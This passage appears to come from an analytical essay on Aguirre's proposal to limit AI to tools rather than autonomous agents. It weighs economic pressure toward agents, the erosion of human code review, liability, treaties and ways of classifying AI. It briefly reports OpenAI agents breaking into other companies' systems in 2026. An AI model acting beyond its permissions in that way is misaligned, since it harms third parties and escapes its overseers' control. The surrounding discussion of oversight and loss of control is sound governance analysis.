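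Branwen also counts choices inside the computation as actions. A neural network can decide which part of an image to examine and how long to work on a hard question. During training, a program can select the most useful examples or even design the next network. He adds a logical argument that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to just answer. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out any harm the agent does while it learns.

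These examples involve very different kinds of agency. A program that chooses the next temperature is an agent in Branwen's sense, but it isn't dangerous. A technician could run the ten tests for it, as Karnofsky suggested for a tool that needed more data. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself in a simulation, and the finished program could show a human player the move it selected. The argument gives developers a good reason to let systems make choices while they learn, but a much weaker reason to let the finished system act unsupervised.

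This separation has limits. The technician causes little delay when there are ten tests, but with ten million the laboratory would want the system to control the equipment itself, and the economic argument applies again. Bengio and colleagues would add that training a network by reward can leave it with goals even if its developer later removes its ability to act.

### What firms and programmers have gained

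Large firms are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Use within any one kind of work is still low. Across all respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

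The financial results have not kept pace. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* reports that 37% of respondents saw some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before. The question covered all AI, not just agents, and a constant share could hide larger gains at the firms that benefit. The result still gives little support to the idea that agents are already too profitable for any firm to refuse.

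Programming is a better test because it leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. They compared similar developers before and after they adopted each generation of tools, and measured coding activity by commits, or saved changes. Commits rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

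These figures suggest that most of the benefit came before full autonomy. An increase of 180% rather than 140% means 2.8 times the original activity rather than 2.4, which is only about 17% more. But autonomous agents are the newest of these tools, so developers may still be learning to use them.

Much of the extra coding activity never reached users. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the results, an increase of up to 180% in coding led to about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The study found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

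Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the work people still do. The effect of such a low number is easy to see in the formula that economists normally use for a constant elasticity:

Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, each equal to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25, and the equal weights are an illustrative assumption. If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by about 24%. Even with unlimited AI effort, it would rise by only 26%.

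Amdahl's law describes this situation, and a company can respond by removing the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and co-authors, follows 802 developers at a company under a "2x mandate" to raise output with AI. The developers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can review before they become part of the program. As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

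The company kept up by letting more changes through without human review, not by reviewing faster. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but the number with no human review grew ninefold, from about 11 to roughly 99.

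Some of the results favour human review and others favour skipping it. After the mandate, pull requests written by AI attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, so the reviewers who did look found issues to discuss. But the number of changes that each developer later had to undo rose by a factor of 1.4, more slowly than the number of changes overall. Undone changes are a crude measure of quality, since a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, but a manager who looked only at that number would have little reason to bring the reviewers back.

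Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Their staff typically reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor's work is weighted, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for it.

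The evidence supports Branwen's claim that there is pressure to turn tools into agents better than it supports his view of how strong that pressure is. Companies do remove people from a process when they slow it down. But if app usage stays flat because users don't need more apps, removing every reviewer would produce more software without adding much value.

### What people would give up by stopping at tools

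In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" if AI stops short of AGI. He argues that people have barely begun to use existing systems, and that many of the most capable ones are narrow. He also thinks experts with powerful tools can do much of what people hope AGI would do. For example, he argues that physics already has physicists, so it needs better instruments for them more than an artificial physicist.

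AlphaFold is the best evidence that an AI system can be very useful without planning a research programme. Google DeepMind has released its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of the company's researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But AlphaFold needed a well-defined question and well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Few scientific problems come with a dataset like that, which is a practical version of Bostrom's objection to writing separate software for every task.

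General systems have also produced new results, especially in mathematics and computer science, where a computer can check the answer. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which general language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. AlphaEvolve also worked on chip design and data-centre scheduling. For each new problem, its users had to supply a scoring test rather than a large dataset.

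AlphaFold's protein database and AlphaEvolve's faster matrix calculation can't be compared on a common scale. AlphaFold has probably helped more scientists so far, but AlphaEvolve, the general system, was easier to apply to new problems. It is also hard to say whether AlphaEvolve supports Aguirre's argument or Branwen's. It runs many steps without human help, as Branwen would expect, but it acts only on programs in a controlled setting. If the law allowed loops of this kind, stopping at tools would hold science back less.

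The loss would be greater in projects that need somebody to design an experiment, interpret the result and change direction. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong also thought an agent would be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. People can do this work with tools, but more slowly. Aguirre acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

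He replies that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone can still enjoy it later, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. Whether this justifies waiting depends on how much the wait reduces the risk and how many deaths AGI would have prevented in the meantime. Suppose a ten-year wait would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people from 10% to 5%. That would save 400 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million over ten years. If AGI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, waiting would lose 60 million lives and would clearly be worthwhile. If AGI would have prevented nearly all of them, waiting would lose almost 600 million lives, more than it would save. Tools would reduce this loss by preventing some of the same deaths, and anyone who also counts future generations has a stronger reason to wait.

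The economic cost depends on which agents the law bans. If it banned only autonomous coding agents and allowed interactive ones, programmers would keep most of the gains that Demirer and colleagues measured. But users can switch off an interactive agent's approvals, so it would probably count as autonomous too under Aguirre's test. The law would then restrict products that many large firms already use, and "surprisingly little" looks too optimistic.

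### Changing the incentives

Aguirre does not expect companies to resist competitive pressure voluntarily, so he proposes using strict liability and safe harbours to change what is profitable. An insurer that removed its human reviewers would then have to weigh the wages it saved against the damages it might owe.

A rule requiring human checks can work within a country because it removes much of the disadvantage of caution. If every insurer has to keep a human check, none loses customers to a faster rival that has dropped it. Aviation regulators require two pilots on large airliners, although autopilots do much of the flying. Branwen would point out that airlines still have a reason to lobby for one pilot, and that the human check may not improve safety, but the rule has held for decades.

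Liability is much weaker between countries. An American court can order an American company to pay damages, but it has little power over a Chinese state laboratory, just as a Chinese court has little power over an American one. For liability to work across borders, rival governments would have to pass similar laws and apply them to their own military and intelligence projects, which they have the strongest reasons to exempt. A participant in the *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* discussion asked whether there was any better solution than a treaty against moving from tools to agents, and nobody offered one that would bind an unwilling state.

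Such a treaty would be difficult to verify if it regulated autonomy directly, because operators could connect a model to a payment system hours after an inspector had watched it answer questions. Large clusters of chips are easier to find, which is one reason Aguirre also wants caps on computation. But rival states would have to accept monitoring in their own data centres. Under his default arrangement, a Chinese operator would depend on an American chip company to keep renewing its licence. China would be unlikely to agree without an equal say in the system, and the United States would have to accept the same scrutiny. Both would also need a way to detect secret clusters and an agreed response to violations.

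Aguirre argues that restraint is in each country's own interest, because a race between the United States and China only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first". This would make cooperation easier, but governments have to believe it. Suppose a government values being first to build a controllable AGI at 10, a loss of control at −100 and mutual restraint at 0. If the chance of losing control is *q*, the expected value of racing while its rival holds back is

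10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*

This is positive when *q* is below about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 50% would stop even without a treaty, but a government that puts it at 5% would be tempted to cheat if there were one. Shared evidence about the risk may therefore matter as much as inspections.

Aguirre also proposes an American "Apollo project" for secure and trustworthy AI, to give governments something else to compete at. It would fund on-chip security mechanisms, formal verification, secure software and the use of AI in science. It could make tools more attractive and supply some of the technology that a treaty would need. But it wouldn't remove the military advantage of a drone that can act faster than its operator, which Branwen gives as an example of the pressure towards agents.

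### How the predictions have fared

The first general-purpose AI systems in wide use were chatbots that answered questions and took almost no action. Karnofsky was right about this, though it surprised many people. In an April 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter gave him credit but thought Branwen was winning the argument, because companies were already turning such models into agents as fast as they could. The adoption of agents since then supports that judgement.

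Yudkowsky's claim that programmers would leave people out when human advice cost too much fits the record of the company that He and co-authors studied. His concern about specifying what users want has held up less well, at least for everyday requests. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion mentioned an old example in which an agent told to fill a cauldron goes to absurd lengths to make sure it is full. Language models usually understand the unstated limits of such a request because they learned from human text. This is progress on a problem that looked very hard in 2012. But the progress is in understanding requests, not in honesty, and the models of 2023 were far weaker than the planners Yudkowsky had in mind.

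Bostrom expected general software to be more valuable than a separate program for every task, and companies have invested accordingly. There is less evidence for his idea that agency might emerge unplanned from a tool's internal search. Today's agents exist mostly because developers deliberately gave models goals, tools and a loop to run in. OpenAI built the systems behind its 2026 break-ins as agents, so they aren't evidence of a tool becoming an agent.

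Branwen predicted the direction of AI development most accurately. Companies are replacing systems that give advice with systems that act, and developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also choose how long to work on a problem, which is one of the internal actions he described. But a reasoning model without access to external tools still only produces text, and AlphaFold remains valuable without any agency. His stronger claim, that tool AIs will be inferior to agents in both intelligence and economic value, is unproven outside areas such as games and programming.

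None of these writers gave a date or a measure of success, so their predictions cannot be scored exactly. A clearer test, suggested by advanced chess, is whether companies in the coming years keep paying for human review once reviewers introduce more errors than they catch.

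## The case against classifying systems by these three properties

Branwen and Aguirre disagree about whether tools can compete with agents, but both assume that people can tell the two apart. Several reasons to doubt this follow, most of them from writers working on other problems. Some definitions of intelligence already include generality and the pursuit of goals. Whether a system counts as an agent may depend on who describes it. Other researchers use different lists of properties. The danger may also depend more on what people let a system do than on the system itself.

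### Intelligence that already includes generality

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of an agent π. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game or an exam. It gives the agent observations and rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

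The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people would predict that 10 follows 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

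Suppose there were only three environments: two puzzles with complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and a board game with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that plays the game perfectly but fails both puzzles scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that earns 0.6 and 0.5 on the puzzles and 0.1 in the game scores

1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/1,024 × 0.1 ≈ 0.213

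This is more than 200 times the specialist's score, although the specialist is far better at the game.

The chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because Legg and Hutter's formula mostly measures breadth. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked before. By Aguirre's test, Deep Blue would be intelligent but narrow. If the formula were used instead, the region of his diagram for intelligent but narrow systems would be almost empty.

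The formula also includes the pursuit of goals, since an agent scores well only by collecting reward, which often takes planning. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. Sliding down on the next turn gives 16 times the reward of one turn's rest. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom. By this definition, the deliberately "myopic" models that Aguirre suggests would also be less intelligent.

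Aguirre's broader definition of intelligence, as the ability to "plan and execute" activities that serve a set of goals, has the same overlap. He could reply that he only needs his narrower definition, competence at cognitive tasks, which is the one his legal tests rely on. An overlap between definitions doesn't show that the underlying properties are inseparable, and whether they rise together in real systems is a statistical question. The formula also includes less of autonomy than it might seem to. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal is part of the environment, and an action can be any output, including an answer to an exam question. A model could score well on a chemistry exam without having goals of its own or acting outside the exam. The formula also has no term for human oversight.

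This is a good reply, but the legal tests still overlap somewhat. Only general models have to match experts across a broad range of tasks, so regulators would have to rate a model's generality before they could rate its intelligence.

Aguirre thinks that under a limit on computation, developers might use half of their budget for general training and the other half to make the model superhuman in a few fields. Read literally, his tests would rate such a model strong in generality but weak in intelligence, because it isn't an expert across a broad range. If it were also passive, it would be in RT-1, with no duties before training. A passive model with the same superhuman skills but no general ability would also be in RT-1, because it would be strong only in intelligence. Adding broad general competence to a passive superhuman specialist would therefore leave its tier unchanged.

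Aguirre could not use the formula as a neutral standard instead, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the program. Legg and Hutter say this makes little difference to complexity for reasonable machines, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitably chosen machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. For example, if a language could describe chess in one symbol but needed thousands for every other environment, Deep Blue would score very highly. Nobody can compute the score exactly either, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition rather than a practical test.

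### Agency as a way of describing a system

Autonomy poses a different problem because observers may disagree about whether a system is acting at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this by asking which description of a system is most useful. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three levels of description, which he called stances.

A thermostat can be described from all three stances. From the physical stance, a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. From the design stance, the device is built to turn on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees. From the intentional stance, the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder, and acts on that belief. The intentional stance is unnecessary here because an observer can already predict what the thermostat will do from its design. It is more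 useful for a chess computer, whose next move hardly anyone could predict from its circuits. An observer who assumes the computer wants to win can predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing.

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further and argue that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on the frame.

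The thermostat's boundary could enclose only the control unit, or also the temperature sensor and the boiler. The source of action depends on which causes the observer includes. An observer who leaves out the person who turned the dial would say the thermostat started the heating, while one who includes that person might say the person did.

A system's goal is even harder to identify. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees looks as if 20 degrees were its goal. Observers can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, because if every outcome is worth zero to a system, whatever it does is optimal. They therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Adaptation also depends on what counts as a change, since a working thermostat changes its output when the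 room cools but always follows the same rule.

An AI system's rating depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model by itself only produces text, but with a scaffold and a payment tool it can book holidays. Aguirre's tests don't specify whether to rate the model alone or the model with these additions.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They show convincingly that observers have to make choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is weaker. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet police can enforce speed limits because everyone agrees to measure a car's speed relative to the road. A statute could similarly fix the boundary of an AI system, for example as the model plus any software that a competent programmer could add within a week.

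Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames. By that standard, the broken thermostat has no meaningful goal, because "it always outputs 20" predicts its behavior just as well. Assuming that a coding agent is trying to make a program pass its tests helps predict that it will try another change after a failure, which would be hard to predict from the numbers in its network.

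Frame-dependence is also less of a problem for Aguirre than for Bengio and colleagues. Their Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and no one can confirm that without deciding what counts as having a goal. Aguirre's autonomy test doesn't mention goals, so an inspector can apply it by counting steps and approvals. Someone still has to decide how little oversight counts as autonomy, but that is an ordinary problem in drafting a law.

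### A different list of properties

Even if each property is clear enough, these three may be the wrong ones. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) keep autonomy and generality but replace intelligence with efficacy and goal complexity. They derive their list from seven definitions of AI agents in computer science and rate each property from 0 to 5.

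The autonomy scale is adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars and runs from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that needs no oversight. Generality runs from no ability at all to the ability to perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. Goal complexity depends on how many steps and subgoals a task involves and how much they conflict. Switching off a light is simple, while choosing an interest rate for a national economy is much harder.

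Efficacy is a system's ability to change its surroundings. It combines the size of the system's effects with the kind of environment it operates in. In a simulated environment, people can often undo what the system does. In a mediated one, the system affects the world only through people, for example by giving them advice. In a physical one, it handles objects itself. A system with limited effects scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in a physical one. A system with complete control of a simulation also scores only 3.

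Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the scales to profile four systems. The last column adds the tier each would have under Aguirre's tests, given as a range where the tests are ambiguous.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | RT-1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | RT-1 or RT-2 |
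| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | RT-1 or RT-2 |

The profiles include differences that can be lost in the tiers. A mistake by a Waymo car could kill someone, while a mistake by AlphaGo loses a game. The profiles reflect this with efficacy scores of 4 and 1, but Aguirre's count could put both systems in the same tier. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude can operate a computer. This suggests that autonomy is a poor guide to danger without some measure of what the system can affect.

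However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for performance. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, yet it has the lowest goal complexity of the four systems they rate, below ChatGPT-3.5. This is a serious omission for anyone who worries, as Aguirre does, that AI could outwit the people supervising it.

The efficacy scale also has no clear category for systems that act directly through software. An AI travel agent that pays for flights by itself isn't in a simulation, doesn't act through a person, and doesn't handle objects, so none of the environments fits it well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in a mediated environment but note that it can act more directly through other software. Most commercial AI agents work this way, so a regulator would need a category for them. The ratings are also the two researchers' own judgements, and they say reliable metrics still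 have to be developed.

Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around another list: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is a system's ability to stay consistent in its memory and intentions. The list omits generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the only property named in all three lists.

The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Lassiter and Bent want researchers to test agents in comparable ways, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight that fits different kinds of agent. Aguirre wants to identify systems that people could not control, including very capable models that are not yet agents, so intelligence belongs on his list even if it is unnecessary on the others.

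Aguirre's list is also easier to turn into law. Three properties that are each either strong or weak give eight combinations, whereas four scales with six levels each give 1,296. Legislators would have to group most of those combinations together, and would then face many of the same arguments about thresholds.

Even so, Aguirre's classification could benefit from adding efficacy. His autonomy test already includes a rough version of it, the requirement that actions be relevant to the real world. But he makes an exception for an expert virology system that would otherwise have a low tier, which suggests that the rough version is not enough. On the efficacy scale, a system whose advice could have enormous effects through the people who follow it might score 4, the same as the self-driving car.

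### Capability and the power people grant

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, and they see a case for reassessing each deployment regularly. This raises the question of whether regulators should classify the technology at all, or only its uses.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, offers a theory that favours regulating uses of AI. Narayanan (2026) restates it in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same stages as earlier technologies. They don't consider it minor, and compare it to the industrial revolution.

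In the first stage, models become more capable. Companies then build products that make the capability useful, as coding agents did for language models. Early adopters find out what works. Finally, organisations adapt by changing jobs, training and laws, which Narayanan expects to take decades. Factory owners gained little when they first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators. They took 40 years to work out that electricity let them put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the factory around an assembly line.

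On this view, a capability has little effect until people build it into something and rely on it, so the power people give a system matters more than how capable it is. A wrong answer from a model that helps with homework can do limited damage, but if an ambulance service lets the same model decide where to send its vehicles, a wrong answer could kill someone. A law based on this idea would regulate what the ambulance service may delegate to a model, and might not need to define intelligence or generality.

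Some existing law already classifies AI by risk. Aguirre describes the EU AI Act as prohibiting unacceptable risks, regulating high-risk AI and putting few or no requirements on the rest. He expects it to reduce some risks but complains that it exempts military AI and restricts deployment in Europe without preventing anyone from developing superintelligence.

Aguirre's best reply to the deployment view is that the people who limit a system's power may not keep control of the system. He argues that regulators should expect even closed models to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure. An ambulance service that limits what its own copy may do can't limit what a criminal does with another copy.

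A system might also gain power that nobody gave it. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, no customer had adopted them for that purpose, and no organisation had adapted to them. Slow adoption limits harms that require widespread use, but it offers little protection when one developer runs a dangerous system in its own laboratory.

Narayanan says his framework applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, though he doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. Aguirre expects self-improvement to produce a runaway increase in capability. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will advance, which a better classification wouldn't settle.

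In the meantime, regulators can use both approaches for different harms. A system's use is the better guide to harms like faulty medical recommendations or unfair refusals of benefits, because the same model may be harmless elsewhere. Rules that start at deployment could come too late for a model that could help someone make a virus, or that could break into computers without being told to. Aguirre's scheme already combines the two approaches to some extent, since the duties for RT-1 systems depend on their risk and use.

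### From a diagram to a legal line

Aguirre defends his grades of AI as convenient names for points on continuous spectra, "even if they are reductive". The same defence applies to autonomy, generality and intelligence.

This is enough for a diagram meant to show which combination to worry about. It isn't obviously enough for a law, although laws often divide a continuum. People mature gradually, but a voting age works because a birth certificate shows who qualifies. Aguirre's caps on computation are similar. He wants the limits on superintelligence to be "as unambiguous as possible", and a limit on the number of operations comes close. He concedes that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI.

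The difficulty of classifying systems matters less for liability than for licensing. Courts already apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and they apply them after an accident, when they can examine what the system did. A company that is unsure whether its product is highly autonomous can reduce its autonomy or seek a safe harbour in advance. The uncertainty might even help Aguirre, since he wants companies to stay well away from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

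A licence is different because the developer needs to know before training whether it must have one. The duties also jump from registration at RT-2 to prior approval at RT-3. Few companies would accept the stricter duty without disputing how the regulator measured the model, and a vague test would give them good grounds to do so.

Someone would also have to define the terms. For liability, Aguirre assigns this to consortia of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies. The companies understand the technology best, but they would also profit from a definition that excluded their own products. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI often present value judgements as technical ones. For example, the people who define a "broad range" of tasks might include programming, law and finance but leave out teaching small children. A model could then count as general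 even if it were no use for that teaching, because of their judgement about whose work matters.

The standard for intelligence could also change. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people have kept changing it as AI improves. Aguirre's comparison with human experts seems more stable, but experts now use AI themselves. If a regulator compared a new model with radiologists who had the latest diagnostic software, the threshold would rise whenever the software improved, and increasingly capable models could stay below it. A statute that used this test would have to specify experts working without AI, and regulators would have to keep finding such experts.

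## Do autonomy, generality and intelligence rise together?

Aguirre's scheme works only if developers can raise one property without raising the others, wherever legislators set the thresholds. In footnote 124 of his essay, Aguirre concedes that the properties tend to rise together, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. If every such system is easy to turn into an agent, all the smart general oracles he wants developers to keep building would fall in the triple intersection under his legal test.

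Aguirre suggests two remedies to try: "myopic" models that plan badly, and pure oracles that avoid questions about what to do. If asked to plan six months of experiments for a chemist, a myopic model would do it badly, while an oracle might be able to do it well but would refuse. Aguirre gives no evidence that either approach works.

### Fewer mistakes, longer runs

The simplest reason to expect a link between intelligence and autonomy is that a system that makes fewer mistakes can work for longer without help. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, the steps don't affect each other, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *n* gives

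*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

At 97% success per step, a system has an even chance of finishing about 23 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing about 138, which is six times as many because the error rate is six times lower. When errors are rare, the number of steps a system has an even chance of finishing is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains in the length of a run. Suppose a system has even odds of finishing a single step, and the number of steps it can finish at those odds doubles every year. Its accuracy per step would have to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. The last improvement is only about 4 percentage points, but it extends the run from 8 steps to 16.

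Even odds of success are too low for most unsupervised work. Few travellers would give their credit card to an agent that fails half the time. For a 90% chance of success, the run shrinks to about 3 steps at 97% accuracy per step and 21 at 99.5%. The more accurate system can still run about six times as long, but a system needs very high accuracy before people can leave it unsupervised for long.

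The formula also assumes that the risk of failure stays the same throughout a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that this is roughly true of AI agents. Each agent would then have a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long. In METR's data, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were between a quarter and a sixth as long.

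Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Researchers describe this with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting as far as time *t* without failing is

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale, and κ determines how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is lower. One analysis estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. If an agent completes a one-hour task half the time, its chance of completing a two-hour task is 25% if the risk is constant, 27% to 35% using the estimates for leading models, and 41% using the estimate for people.

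However, the decline may come from differences between tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of failure at each step, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the rate among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, although the risk within each task never changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations, unlike curves of success against task length. By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that in the business decisions it tested, the risk of failure rose over long runs and performance could collapse within 16 steps.

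The figures of 23 and 138 steps are therefore only illustrations. Fewer mistakes per step should still lengthen a run under any of these patterns, so competence increases autonomous capability. But the model has to improve at the steps the agent takes. A model could get better at organic chemistry without getting better at filling in web forms.

### What benchmark scores have in common

In practice, AI models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in exactly the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

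Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern behind such correlations. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variance between models, then the sum that explains the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, explained about half of the variance. It gave positive weights to tests as different as doctoral-level science questions and computer programming, so it looks like general capability.

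The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Two models with the same general capability can apparently differ in how well they handle agentic tasks.

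In Aguirre's terms, the large component suggests that intelligence and generality rise together, at least in language models. The small component is weak evidence that skill at acting can vary separately from both. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with estimates based on the five most similar cases, which may have made the overall pattern look more regular than it is. The tests also measure how well a model performs, not how much oversight it has. Lassiter and Bent similarly criticize a leaderboard for AI agents because its benchmarks cover specific capabilities rather than the dimensions of agency.

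Improvements can also be uneven. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) reports that reasoning models do far better than earlier models on the abstract ARC-AGI puzzles, but only slightly better at translation and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The MMLU result is weak evidence of uneven improvement because models already score close to the maximum and have little room to improve.

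### Why a correlation doesn't settle the question

Even if autonomy, generality and intelligence were perfectly correlated across existing models, developers might still be able to separate them. More expensive phones, for example, tend to have both better cameras and faster processors because people who pay more want both, but a manufacturer could still put an excellent camera in a slow phone.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer can only raise all the scores together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early language models fit the deep world, because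 training on ordinary web text let them beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Two abilities can be correlated just because both improve over time. Suppose each AI company has one team that improves its models' chemistry skills and another that improves their web browsing, and both scores rise by 10 points a year. Across five years of models, the scores would be almost perfectly correlated, yet a company could close its web-browsing team without affecting its chemistry scores. Epoch AI warns that release dates and training compute affect its own correlations in this way.

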